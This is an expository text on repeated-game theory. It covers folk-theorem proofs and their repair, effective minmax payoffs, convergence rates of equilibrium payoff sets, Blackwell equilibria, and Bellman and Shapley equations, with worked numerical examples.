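Suppose each of three players starts a period with a payoff of 2 and can give up 3 units to reduce one other player's payoff by 1. Doing so is never worthwhile in the stage game, so its only equilibrium gives (2, 2, 2). No player can get more than 2, so Friedman's theorem does not cover any other payoff vector.

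If two players both spend against the third, they hold that player to 0 and get −1 each. All three players cannot be minmaxed at once, because that would take six acts of destruction and the players can carry out only three per period. Theorem 2 still applies because the feasible set is three-dimensional.

If the target is (1, 1, 1), the players can follow a public signal under which nobody spends with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, player 1 spends against player 2, player 2 against player 3, and player 3 against player 1. Everyone gets 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so the average is 1.

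After punishing player 1, the players follow a signal under which player 1 spends against player 2 with probability 1/4 and against player 3 with probability 1/4. Nobody else spends. This gives x(1) = (1/2, 7/4, 7/4), and the vectors for the other two players are the same with the roles exchanged. Each player therefore gets 1/2 after being punished and 7/4 after helping to punish someone else.

The greatest temptation to deviate from a reward phase is player 1's when the signal says to spend after player 1's own punishment. Refusing saves 3 today, so player 1 obeys if δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 6. Six periods of punishment are never enough. A punisher with all T periods ahead compares −1 for T periods and 7/4 afterwards with keeping 2 today and then suffering a punishment. The punisher goes ahead if

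−(1 − δᵀ) + (7/4)δᵀ ≥ 2(1 − δ) + (1/2)δᵀ⁺¹.

Together, these two conditions require T to be long enough to deter deviation but short enough that the punishers will wait for their reward. Seven periods of punishment work when δ is at least about 0.961, nine when it is at least about 0.926, and twenty when it is at least about 0.963. Nine periods is the length that requires the least patience with these strategies, though other strategies may require less.

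### A gap in the original proof

Fudenberg and Maskin chose a point v′ in the interior of F* that gives every player less than v does. They then formed each vector x(i) by adding a small amount to everyone's payoff in v′ except player i's. Full dimensionality makes this possible, because F* extends in every direction around an interior point.

But v′ may not exist, because the target may lie on the lower boundary of the feasible set, where no feasible vector gives every player less. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) report this gap in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, after Peter Sørensen pointed it out to them.

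For example, suppose three players choose by majority vote among four outcomes, which pay (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 3). If no outcome wins a majority, they get the fourth. Any two players can hold the third to 0. The feasible set is three-dimensional, but the players' payoffs always add up to at least 3, so no feasible vector gives all of them less than the target (1, 1, 1).

The theorem survives because the proof never needs a vector that is worse for everyone. It needs vectors that are worse for one player at a time, such as x(1) = (0.8, 1.1, 1.1), x(2) = (1.1, 0.8, 1.1) and x(3) = (1.1, 1.1, 0.8). Abreu and colleagues construct them in general as

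x(i) = (1 − ε)v + ε[(1 − η)s(i) + ηy(i)],

where ε and η are small positive numbers. Here s(i) is a feasible vector with the lowest possible payoff for player i, and the vectors y(i) satisfy yᵢ(i) < yᵢ(j) for every other player j. With full dimensionality, we can get y(i) by taking an interior point of the feasible set and slightly raising everyone's payoff except player i's.

This mixture has the required properties. If ε is small, x(i) stays near v, so all payoffs stay above 0. If η is also small, moving from v towards the bracketed mixture lowers player i's payoff, because player i's lowest feasible payoff is at most 0. For player i, s(i) is at least as bad as s(j) and y(i) is strictly worse than y(j), so xᵢ(i) < xᵢ(j).

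### No two players with the same interests

The repair uses full dimensionality only to find the vectors y(i), and Abreu and colleagues show that the folk theorem holds under the weaker condition that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff function is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, uᵢ = c + duⱼ with d > 0, so they rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, in the same way.

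To see why, take any two players, and assume that neither is indifferent among all outcomes. (An indifferent player can never get more than the minmax payoff, so there would be nothing to prove.) If the two players' utilities are not equivalent, there are two feasible payoff vectors that they rank in opposite ways. Collect such vectors for every pair of players.

Each player i ranks the whole collection of vectors from worst to best. The vector y(i) is a weighted average that puts the largest weight on player i's worst vector, the next largest on the second worst, and so on, using the same list of weights for every player. No other assignment of these weights gives player i less. Players i and j disagree about the order of at least two vectors, so player j's assignment is different and yᵢ(i) < yᵢ(j).

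The voting game shows how the conditions differ. Suppose the players can vote only for the first three outcomes and each get 1 if there is no majority. Their payoffs now always add up to 3, so the feasible set is a flat triangle and full dimensionality fails. But no two players have equivalent utilities, and the vectors x(1), x(2) and x(3) still work. Full dimensionality would let the players adjust all of their payoffs independently, but punishing one player at a time only requires making that player worse off relative to each of the others.

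Abreu and colleagues also replace the fixed punishment length T with a single probability q. The players minmax player i for one period, after which a public signal continues the punishment with probability q and otherwise moves them to x(i). The process repeats until the punishment ends. Player i's average payoff Lᵢ at the start of the punishment satisfies Lᵢ = δ[qLᵢ + (1 − q)xᵢ(i)], so

Lᵢ = δ(1 − q)xᵢ(i)/(1 − δq).

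For fixed q, this approaches xᵢ(i) as δ approaches 1, just as pᵢ did. The punishment lasts 1/(1 − q) periods on average, and it is enough to choose q so that this average length exceeds dᵢ/xᵢ(i) for every player i. The other checks work as before. The players need to know only whom they are punishing, not how many periods remain.

The condition on utilities is often necessary too. Let fᵢ be player i's lowest payoff in F*, which is usually the minmax payoff. Suppose that no action profile can hold two players to these lowest payoffs at once when each can choose a best reply. Then the folk theorem fails whenever two players, i and j, have equivalent utilities. If it held, some equilibrium would bring both players close to their lowest payoffs, since whatever is worst for one is also worst for the other. In the worst such equilibrium, a deviation in the first period could not be punished with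 a lower continuation payoff for either player. The first-period actions would therefore have to keep both players' best-reply payoffs close to fᵢ and fⱼ, which the supposition rules out for patient players.

The matching game does not meet this assumption, because if players 1 and 2 choose A and player 3 chooses B, neither player 1 nor player 2 can produce a match alone. Abreu and colleagues therefore give a more general necessary condition: whenever a group of players all have equivalent utilities, some action profile must hold the whole group to its lowest payoffs at once. The matching game fails this condition because the three players' lowest payoffs in F* are 0, but against any action profile at least one of them has an action that yields 1/4 or more. The two-player theorem needs no condition on utilities because two players can always minmax each other. If players can observe mixed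 actions, the general condition is also sufficient.

### Making punishers randomize

So far the proofs have assumed that players can see one another's mixed actions. Suppose instead that they see only the actions played, and that minmaxing player i requires player j to choose between two actions by tossing a coin. If one action gives player j a higher payoff today, player j will prefer to play it every time.

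The others can detect an action that player j should never choose, and punish it as before. For actions that player j may choose, Fudenberg and Maskin remove the temptation by adjusting player j's later payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, give a particularly simple version. Let rⱼ be the average payoff that player j actually receives during the T periods of punishing player i, discounted within those periods. Afterwards, instead of xⱼ(i), player j gets

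xⱼ(i) − zⱼ, where zⱼ = rⱼ(1 − δᵀ)/δᵀ.

Player j's average payoff from the start of the punishment is then

(1 − δᵀ)rⱼ + δᵀ(xⱼ(i) − zⱼ) = δᵀxⱼ(i),

whichever of the permitted actions player j chose. Any gain during the punishment lowers later payoffs by exactly the same discounted amount, and any loss raises them. Player j is therefore indifferent and willing to randomize in the required proportions.

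With δ = 0.99 and T = 10, for example, zⱼ is about 0.106 times rⱼ. A punisher who averaged 2 during the punishment gets about 0.21 less per period afterwards, while one who averaged −1 gets about 0.11 more. For fixed T, the adjustment shrinks to 0 as δ approaches 1, so the strict inequalities between the vectors x(i) still hold for δ close enough to 1. Full dimensionality makes the adjusted payoffs feasible, because each punisher's payoff can be changed separately while player i's stays the same.

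Abreu and colleagues make the same correction with probabilities, since they do not assume full dimensionality. Let c be a payoff vector that gives player i the same as x(i) but gives player j more. After each period of punishment, the public signal sometimes selects c when it would otherwise have selected x(i). If player j chose action a, it does so with probability

p(a) = (1 − δ)[u* − uⱼ(a)] / (δ[cⱼ − xⱼ(i)]),

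where uⱼ(a) is player j's expected payoff from a against the others' punishment actions and u* is the highest such payoff among the actions that player j may choose. The expected later gain exactly offsets the loss from choosing a less profitable action. If that loss is 1, cⱼ exceeds xⱼ(i) by 0.2 and δ is 0.99, the required probability is about 5 per cent.

This method requires a vector c that changes player j's payoff without changing player i's. Such a vector may not exist if the feasible payoffs of players i and j lie on a line. But since their utilities are not equivalent, the line slopes downwards, so whatever hurts player i helps player j. Minmaxing player i is then a best reply for player j, who needs no extra incentive to randomize.

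The adjusted payoffs have to be exact, because even a small error would make punishers strictly prefer one action. This matters when players have no public signal and must alternate between action profiles instead. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin said that the folk theorem would still hold approximately in that case. In their 1991 paper they call this misleading, because the proof would fail if players could reach the adjusted payoffs only approximately and punishers had to randomize unobserved. They solve this by constructing fixed sequences of actions that yield the required payoffs exactly and keep every continuation payoff close to them. The 1991 result therefore needs neither public signals nor observable mixed actions.

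The size of zⱼ depends on δ, and *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that this fine-tuning is unavoidable when punishers must be made indifferent in this way.

### When several players share the same interests

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dropped the condition on utilities and changed the minmax payoff instead. Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the definition as follows. Let N(i) be the group of players whose utilities are equivalent to player i's, including player i. The effective minmax payoff of player i is

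mᵢ* = min over a of max over k in N(i) of max over aₖ of uᵢ(aₖ, a₋ₖ).

Wen's definition lets any one member of the group respond to the punishment, rather than only player i, because every member wants to raise player i's payoff. The resulting payoff is therefore at least as high as the ordinary minmax payoff.

No subgame-perfect equilibrium can give player i less than mᵢ*, for the same reason that the matching game has a lower bound of 1/4. Whatever the players plan, some member of player i's group, who shares i's interests, can deviate and secure at least mᵢ* for player i today. Later payoffs cannot fall below the group's worst equilibrium payoff. In the matching game, all three players belong to the same group, and mᵢ* is 1/4 if they can randomize. If they could use only pure actions, two players would always choose the same action and the third could match them. The effective minmax payoff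 would then be 1, and (1, 1, 1) would be the only equilibrium payoff vector.

Wen also proved the converse, that patient players can support any feasible payoff vector that gives every player more than the effective minmax payoff. The proof gives each group of equivalent players a common punishment, because it is impossible to reward one member while punishing another. No member can gain by deviating today during the punishment, and the players outside the group are rewarded for carrying it out. With two players, or when no players have equivalent utilities, the new bound allows the same payoff vectors as the old one. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends the result to stage games in which players may move one after another.

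Benoît and Krishna restrict their main theorem to pure or observable mixed actions. Abreu and colleagues warn that unobserved randomizing can cause trouble when a group of players has equivalent utilities. Several members of such a group may have to randomize during its punishment, and adjusting one member's later payoff also changes the others'.

Equivalent players do not always raise the bound. Suppose that in the matching game player 3 instead gets 1 when the three actions do not all match and 0 when they do. Players 1 and 2 still have identical payoffs, but if they both choose A while player 3 chooses B, neither of them can produce a match alone. Player 3 could produce one by switching to A, but would then get 0 instead of 1. The effective minmax payoff of players 1 and 2 is therefore 0, the same as their ordinary minmax payoff.

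## What the limit says about a given discount factor

Actual players have some particular discount factor, such as 0.9 or 0.98, and the folk theorem is about what happens as δ approaches 1. What it implies for them depends on the order of its quantifiers. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- *Payoff by payoff.* For every feasible v that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that V(δ) contains v at every higher δ.
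- *The whole set.* For every ε > 0 there is a threshold below 1 such that, at every higher δ, each vector in F* lies within ε of some vector in V(δ).
- *One strategy profile.* For every such v there is a single strategy profile that yields v and is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ above some threshold.

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem is the claim about each payoff vector separately. It implies the claim about the whole set if at least one feasible vector gives every player more than their minmax payoff. Mixing a little of that vector into any vector in F* produces a nearby vector to which the theorem applies. Since F* is closed and bounded, every point of F* is within ε of one of finitely many such nearby vectors, and the highest of their discount factor thresholds works for all of them.

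With public randomization, for any margin η > 0, one discount factor is enough for all feasible payoff vectors that give each player at least η more than their minmax payoff. These vectors form a polytope with finitely many corners, and the theorem gives a threshold for each corner. When δ is above the highest threshold, V(δ) contains all the corners, and the players can use an initial public signal to reach the rest of the polytope. As η shrinks to 0, however, the required discount factor may rise to 1.

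The claim about a single strategy profile is true only in some games. If the punishers use pure actions, the strategies in the earlier proofs have a fixed punishment length and do not depend on δ. But if the punishers have to randomize and the other players can't observe their randomization, the strategies do depend on δ, and this may be unavoidable.

### Continuity and jumps

As δ varies, V(δ) can be discontinuous in two ways, by losing payoff vectors in the limit or by gaining them. It is *upper hemicontinuous* at δ if it loses none, meaning that whenever discount factors δ₁, δ₂, … converge to δ and vectors in V(δ₁), V(δ₂), … converge to v, v belongs to V(δ). It is *lower hemicontinuous* at δ if it gains none, meaning that for every sequence δ₁, δ₂, … converging to δ, each vector in V(δ) is the limit of some sequence of vectors in V(δ₁), V(δ₂), ….

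Fudenberg and Maskin note that V(δ) is upper hemicontinuous at every δ below 1. Roughly, this is because an equilibrium only requires that deviating be no better than complying. This is a weak inequality, so it still holds in the limit, and discounting makes the effect of distant payoffs negligible. This is why the thresholds so far have taken the form δ ≥ 1/2 and not δ > 1/2. If v is an equilibrium payoff at every discount factor just above 1/2, it is also one at 1/2.

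Lower hemicontinuity can fail. In the game where ever-longer punishments failed, V(δ) contains only (1, 1) when δ is below 1/2, but contains the whole segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at δ = 1/2. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, a prisoner's dilemma, V(δ) also jumps at 1/2. A small error in estimating δ can therefore greatly change the predicted set of equilibrium payoffs.

In these terms, the folk theorem means that the equilibrium set is lower hemicontinuous at δ = 1. This fails in the three-player matching game, and it can also fail with only two players when observation is imperfect. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin in which the equilibrium set is discontinuous at δ = 1 because players cannot see each other's moves directly.

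### How fast the gap closes

Although V(δ) converges to F* as δ approaches 1, F* may be a poor approximation to V(0.98). Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, measured the gap between F* and V(δ) as the largest distance from a vector in F* to the nearest equilibrium payoff vector. If F* has full dimension and monitoring is perfect, the gap is at most K√(1 − δ), where the constant K depends on the stage game. In some games the gap is exactly of order √(1 − δ).

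The square root comes from a conflict between deterring a deviation and getting somebody to punish it. Suppose that player 1's payoff is never below player 2's at any point of F*, that minmaxing player 1 costs player 2 an amount c per period, and that both minmax payoffs are 0. Let v₁ be player 1's lowest equilibrium payoff, and suppose that player 1 could gain g today by deviating. Since v₁ is already the lowest payoff available, the players cannot threaten player 1 with anything worse afterwards. All they can do is hold player 1 to 0 for T periods first. This deters the deviation only if

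(1 − δᵀ)v₁ ≥ (1 − δ)g.

Player 2 must be willing to carry out the punishment. It costs c for T periods, and player 2's payoff afterwards is at most player 1's, so we also need

δᵀv₁ ≥ (1 − δᵀ)c.

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling 1 − δᵀ gives

v₁ ≥ √((1 − δ)gc/δᵀ),

which is at least √((1 − δ)gc).

For instance, let g = c = 1 and δ = 0.98. If v₁ is 0.1, the punishment must last at least 12 periods to deter player 1, but player 2 will accept no more than 4. If v₁ is 0.2, deterring player 1 takes at least 6 periods and player 2 will accept up to 9, so a punishment of 6 to 9 periods meets both requirements.

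Hörner and Takahashi's example has only two actions per player.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing L, but loses 1 per period by doing so. Player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 by playing D. F* is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 1), and player 2 never gets more than player 1. If the players are supposed to play (D, R), player 1 can gain 1 by switching to U. So this is the case g = c = 1, and the argument suggests that equilibrium payoffs cannot come much closer to (0, 0) than √(1 − δ).

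That argument is a heuristic, because the worst equilibrium need not start with (D, R) and the punishment need not consist of T periods of minmaxing in a row. The proof uses a line through (0, −1/2) and (p, 0), where p is as large as possible with all of V(δ) on or to the right of the line. Some equilibrium payoff vector v then lies on the line. The continuation payoffs in that equilibrium lie on or to the right of the line, so today's expected payoffs must lie on or to the left of it. In this game the difference between the two players' payoffs equals the probability that player 2 chooses L, and on that side of the line the difference is at most 1/2. Player 2 therefore plays R with probability at least 1/2, and player 1 could get at least 1/2 today by choosing U.

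From tomorrow on, player 1 gets at least p, because no vector in V(δ) gives player 1 less. On the other side of the ledger, player 1's equilibrium payoff v₁ is at most p/(1 − 2p), the value at which the line crosses the diagonal. Hence

p/(1 − 2p) ≥ (1 − δ)/2 + δp,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ √(1 − δ) / (2 + 2√(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.98, no subgame-perfect equilibrium has payoffs within about 0.062 of (0, 0).

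Hörner and Takahashi show that the gap is never of a larger order by modifying Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies so that the punishment length grows with δ. The punishment lasts T periods, where T is the smallest integer for which 1 − δᵀ exceeds √(1 − δ). This gives 8 periods at δ = 0.98 and 101 at δ = 0.9999. The payoffs after the punishment differ from the target by an amount of order √(1 − δ), which is just enough to reward the punishers.

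### Where convergence is faster

The square-root rate applies to the worst corner of F* in the worst games. Under perfect monitoring, convergence is slow only near corners where some player gets exactly the minmax payoff. Patient players can attain the payoffs at other corners exactly. In the 2×2 game, the efficient vector (1, 1) is a stage-game equilibrium payoff, so it belongs to V(δ) at every δ.

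The slow convergence at (0, 0) also depends on the exact payoffs. In the example, player 1 gets 0 from both actions while player 2 plays L, so the punishment can delay player 1's later payoffs but cannot impose a loss. If (D, L) instead gives player 1 −0.1, F* stays the same, but the players can require player 1 to choose D during the punishment and restart it if player 1 refuses. About ten periods at −0.1 offset a gain of 1, however small player 1's later payoffs are. The punishment therefore no longer has to lengthen as δ rises, and the gap at (0, 0) shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1 − δ.

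Hörner and Takahashi prove that this faster rate holds for generic stage games, meaning an open and dense set of payoff functions. In some games the rate cannot be improved, even after small changes to the payoffs. In others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, V(δ) equals F* once δ is high enough. It is an open question whether any game converges at any other rate.

### Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs before the limit

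Part of the gap between V(δ) and F* comes from impatience and part from the requirement that punishments be credible. We can separate the two by looking at Nash equilibria, which don't require credible punishments. Their payoffs always converge at rate 1 − δ under perfect monitoring, because if the others minmax a deviator forever, the deviator can gain in only one period, which has weight 1 − δ.

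Convergence is slow in the 2×2 game because threats must be credible. The players can reach (1 − δ, 1 − δ) in a Nash equilibrium by starting with (D, R) and using a public signal that, with a small probability each period, moves them to (U, R) for good. Player 1 could get 1 today by switching to U, but the threat of L forever afterwards reduces the value of deviating to 1 − δ, no more than the value of complying. At δ = 0.98 the equilibrium payoffs are (0.02, 0.02), well inside the region that subgame-perfect equilibria cannot reach. Subgame-perfect equilibria also cannot reach (1 − δ, 1 − δ) at any other δ above about 0.93, so in this game the Nash and subgame-perfect payoff sets stay different however patient the players become.

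In their 1990 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin ask when the sets of Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs become identical at some δ below 1. They first show that if each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player exactly the minmax payoff, then every Nash payoff vector is also a subgame-perfect one, although the strategies may differ. The proof starts from any Nash equilibrium and keeps its path of play, but replaces whatever follows a deviation with the deviator's worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. No Nash punishment can be harsher, so nobody gains by deviating, and the new threats are credible.

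The remaining step is to find equilibria that hold a player to the minmax payoff. This is easy, for example, when the minmax actions are pure and every punisher earns more than their own minmax payoff while punishing. The threat of being minmaxed is then enough to deter punishers from deviating, and the threshold for δ is explicit. If all minmax payoffs are 0, no stage-game payoff exceeds 5, and punishers always get at least 1, the sets coincide whenever 5(1 − δ) < 1, or δ > 0.8.

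When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, Fudenberg and Maskin impose two conditions. The minmax point must lie in the interior of the feasible set, so that the players can reward a punisher generously while giving the victim very little. A player who is being minmaxed must also have an action that gives them less than the minmax payoff. The game with mutual punishment at (D, D) meets both conditions, and its zero-payoff equilibrium at δ ≥ 1/2 is an example of the construction. The 2×2 game meets neither, because (0, 0) is a corner of its feasible set and player 1 gets 0 from both actions when minmaxed.

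Even where Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs coincide, they need not include all of F*. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example that satisfies their conditions but where, at every δ below 1, some payoffs above the minmax point cannot be attained in equilibrium.

### Noisy monitoring slows convergence

In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for games in which players see only a noisy public signal of everyone's actions, such as a market price. The signals must be informative enough to detect deviations statistically and identify who deviated. The equilibria are perfect public equilibria, in which strategies depend only on past signals and form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of them. Payoffs still converge to F*. The amount of noise does not affect this limit, but Hörner and Takahashi find that it affects the speed of convergence.

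With perfect monitoring, the threat of punishment doesn't lower equilibrium payoffs, because nobody has to carry it out. When monitoring is noisy, bad signals occur even if everyone cooperates, so the players do carry out punishments. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives (2, 2) and a lone defector gets 3, continuation payoffs must vary with the signal by an amount of order 1 − δ to deter defection.

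The players can do this by shifting payoffs from one to the other along the edge of the equilibrium set. But near its best point the edge curves with a radius of order p, so a sideways shift of size 1 − δ loses about (1 − δ)²/p. Today's payoffs exceed the target by at most about p and have weight 1 − δ, so they can make up for a loss of only about (1 − δ)p. So p must be at least of order √(1 − δ). If every signal is possible after every action profile, no perfect public equilibrium does better. With perfect monitoring, however, these players reach (2, 2) exactly at any δ ≥ 1/3.

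At corners where a player gets exactly the minmax payoff, the effects of noise and of punishment that hurts the punisher compound, and the worst-case convergence rate slows to the fourth root of 1 − δ. The table lists Hörner and Takahashi's rates and their values at 1 − δ = 2 per cent, a discount rate macroeconomists often use.

| Monitoring and payoffs | Gap shrinks like | Value at 1 − δ = 0.02 | To halve it, divide 1 − δ by |
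|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, generic games | 1 − δ | 2% | 2 |
| Perfect, worst case | (1 − δ)^(1/2) | 14% | 4 |
| Public, payoffs strictly above minmax | (1 − δ)^(1/2) | 14% | 4 |
| Public, whole set in the prisoner's dilemma | (1 − δ)^(1/3) | 27% | 8 |
| Public, worst case | (1 − δ)^(1/4) | 38% | 16 |

Estimating the gap in a particular game requires multiplying the percentage by a constant that depends on the stage game and the signals. Hörner and Takahashi leave open how to bound this constant. The rates are more useful for judging how much extra patience is needed to get closer to F*. The square-root rate for public monitoring also needs a mild condition on the stage game if the target gives some player the highest payoff in the game.

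One kind of noise does no more harm than making the players somewhat less patient. Suppose that in each period either everyone sees all the actions, with probability q, or no one sees any. After an unobserved period, the players can repeat the same plan as if that period had not happened. At δ they can therefore support any payoff vector that they could support with perfect monitoring at the discount factor δq/(1 − δ + δq). With δ = 0.98 and q = 1/2, that means every payoff vector in V(0.961).

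### A speed limit for private information

Hörner and Takahashi's rates for noisy monitoring apply to strategies that use only public signals. They suggested that payoffs might converge faster if players also used private information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games*, showed that this hardly helps. Suppose that only one pure action profile can produce a given corner of the feasible set, that this profile is not a stage-game equilibrium, and that every signal has positive probability after every action profile. Then, whether the signals are public or private, for any ε > 0 every Nash equilibrium payoff vector is at least (1 − δ)^(1/2 + ε) away from the corner once δ is close enough to 1.

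To get payoffs close to the corner, the players must choose the right actions almost all the time. They must therefore do so even after most of the unlikely signals, so their behaviour depends very little on the signals. But some player is tempted to deviate today, and such small variations in later play can outweigh that temptation only if δ is very high. The bound does not apply under perfect monitoring, because a deviation leads to a history that never occurs in equilibrium, where the players can punish as harshly as they like without lowering their equilibrium payoffs.

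Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, tightened the result. They let a mediator observe all the signals and hide them from the players, who then have fewer ways to exploit what they know. The mediator can collect signals over about 1/(1 − δ) periods before judging anyone, which makes the evidence more precise but requires larger punishments, and these two effects almost cancel. With finitely many actions, this can improve on public strategies by at most a factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)), and a one-sided prisoner's dilemma attains this bound. Ignoring constants, the factor is about 2 at δ = 0.98 and about 3 at δ = 0.9999.

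The square root here comes from the sharp corners of payoff sets with finitely many actions. If players choose from a continuum of actions and the boundary of the feasible set is smoothly curved, shifting payoffs along it causes a much smaller loss, so the shortfall is of order 1 − δ, with or without the mediator.

### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

All of these results let the players choose their strategies to suit δ, which assumes they know δ exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* drops that assumption. A Blackwell equilibrium is a strategy profile that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is one, with a threshold of 1/2.

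Mixed punishments are the obstacle, because the later adjustment that keeps an unobserved punisher willing to randomize depends on δ. For a ten-period punishment with a given average payoff, the adjustment is about twice as large at δ = 0.98 as at δ = 0.99. An adjustment that makes the punisher indifferent at one of these values therefore gives the punisher a strict preference at the other.

No cleverer adjustment avoids this. Suppose that a player randomizes between two actions and is indifferent at every δ in some interval. The difference between the payoffs from the two actions is a power series in δ,

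D₀ + D₁δ + D₂δ² + …,

where D₀ is the difference today and Dₜ the expected difference t periods later. A power series that equals 0 throughout an interval has only zero coefficients, so D₀ = 0. In a Blackwell equilibrium, players can therefore randomize only between actions that pay them the same today.

This raises the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player. The paper replaces the minmax payoff with a version in which every player who randomizes must be indifferent today. In its example, player 2 chooses among L, M and R, and R is better for player 2 than L whatever player 1 does. An even mixture of L and R would hold player 1 to 1/2, but player 2 is not indifferent between them. A 3-to-1 mixture of L and M is allowed and holds player 1 to 3/4, while pure actions cannot hold player 1 below 1. Payoffs between 1/2 and 3/4 for player 1 are therefore possible when the players know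 δ, but not in a Blackwell equilibrium.

A folk theorem holds again with the new minmax payoff in place of the old. If the set of feasible payoffs above the new bounds has full dimension, every payoff vector v in it is a Blackwell equilibrium payoff vector at every δ above some threshold. Without a public signal, the players may need different sequences of actions to achieve v exactly at different discount factors, because each sequence would yield slightly different payoffs at another δ. Another version of the theorem uses one fixed strategy profile, whose payoffs converge to v as δ approaches 1. In games where pure actions are enough to minmax every player, such as the prisoner's dilemma, not knowing the exact discount factor does not shrink the set of payoffs the players can sustain in the limit.

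The restriction matters more when monitoring is worse, because players then rely more on randomizing. In almost all games with noisy public monitoring and no public randomization, Blackwell equilibria use only pure action profiles and stage-game equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma where players see private signals that are all possible and are independent given the actions, both players defect in every period of any Blackwell equilibrium.

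## The Bellman equation for a set of equilibrium payoffs

The general way to find V(δ) at a fixed discount factor is to solve an equation with V(δ) on both sides. This equation extends the Bellman equation, which solves the same kind of problem for a single decision maker.

### One decision maker

Suppose a person moves between finitely many states. In state s, action a pays u(s, a) today and leads to state s′ tomorrow with probability p(s′ | s, a). If x(s) is the highest average payoff available from state s, then

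x(s) = max over a of [ (1 − δ)u(s, a) + δ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s′) ],

where the sum runs over tomorrow's possible states. This is the Bellman equation, and it has one unknown number for each state.

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by guessing a value for each state, putting the guesses into the right side and using the results as the next guesses. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every state, each bracket differs by at most δd, and so does the largest bracket. The update is therefore a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1, here δ. The update leaves a solution unchanged, so two solutions a distance d apart would satisfy d ≤ δd, which means d = 0 and the solution is unique. Successive guesses converge to it from any starting point. At δ = 0.9, the error falls to a tenth of its size in 22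 rounds.

With finitely many states and actions, for each δ some rule that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal. The payoffs from any such rule solve linear equations whose coefficients are polynomials in δ, so each payoff is a ratio of polynomials in δ. There are finitely many such rules, and two different ratios of polynomials can agree at only finitely many values of δ. The highest payoff from each state is therefore a single ratio of polynomials on each of finitely many intervals of δ.

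For example, suppose a worker can either earn 1 today, or train today without pay and earn 3 tomorrow, after which the skill is obsolete. Working in every period yields an average of 1. Training whenever possible yields 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, a discounted average of 3δ/(1 + δ). The best payoff is therefore 1 if δ ≤ 1/2 and 3δ/(1 + δ) if δ > 1/2.

Policy iteration is a faster method that also uses the linear equations. It solves them for the exact payoffs from one rule, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. According to *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025), this can greatly reduce the number of times the right side of the Bellman equation has to be evaluated.

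### Two players with opposed interests

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley found the corresponding equation for zero-sum games that move between states. Player 1 wants to maximize a payoff and player 2 wants to minimize it. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes the value of a one-shot zero-sum game, meaning the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and to which player 2 can hold player 1:

x(s) = val over (a, b) of [ (1 − δ)u(s, a, b) + δ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) x(s′) ].

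Changing every entry of a payoff matrix by at most d changes its value by at most d, so the right side is still a contraction and the equation has exactly one solution. An ordinary repeated game has only one state, so the solution is the value of the stage game at every δ.

With several states, the solution need not be a ratio of polynomials. In a standard example, player 1 wants to get home and player 2 has a single snowball. Each period player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws.

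| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide** | 0 today, then play again | 1 in every period |
| **Run** | 1 in every period | 0 in every period |

Let x be the value and suppose player 1 runs with probability r. Player 1 expects (1 − r)δx + r if player 2 waits and 1 − r if player 2 throws. The best r makes these equal, so x = 1 − r and δx² − 2x + 1 = 0. The solution is

x = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)).

The value is about 0.91 at δ = 0.99 and 0.99 at δ = 0.9999. Near δ = 1 it equals 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/2) + (1 − δ) − …, a series in powers of the square root of 1 − δ. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value of every finite zero-sum game of this kind has such a series in powers of (1 − δ)^(1/m) for some whole number m. Fractional powers appear because the value of a matrix game is a ratio of polynomials in its entries, as long as the players keep mixing over the same actions. Shapley's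 equation then becomes a system of polynomial equations, whose solutions can involve roots.

Policy iteration is harder to extend to two players. Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, explains that the natural version is a form of Newton's method, which may fail to converge when there is an opponent because the right side of the equation may be neither convex nor concave. The Hoffman–Karp algorithm is safer, but *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* reports that it can be slower in practice than value iteration.

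### The operator B

In both equations, tomorrow's payoff from a given state is a single number. In a general repeated game, tomorrow's payoffs can be any vector in V(δ), and the players can make the choice depend on what they do today, rewarding one action profile with a good equilibrium and punishing a deviation with a bad one. We cannot solve for one equilibrium payoff vector without knowing which others are available, so we have to solve for the whole set.

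Assume perfect monitoring and public randomization, and let V(δ) be the set of payoffs from equilibria in pure actions. This set can be empty. In matching pennies, for instance, each player can secure 1 against any pure action, but the two payoffs add up to 0.

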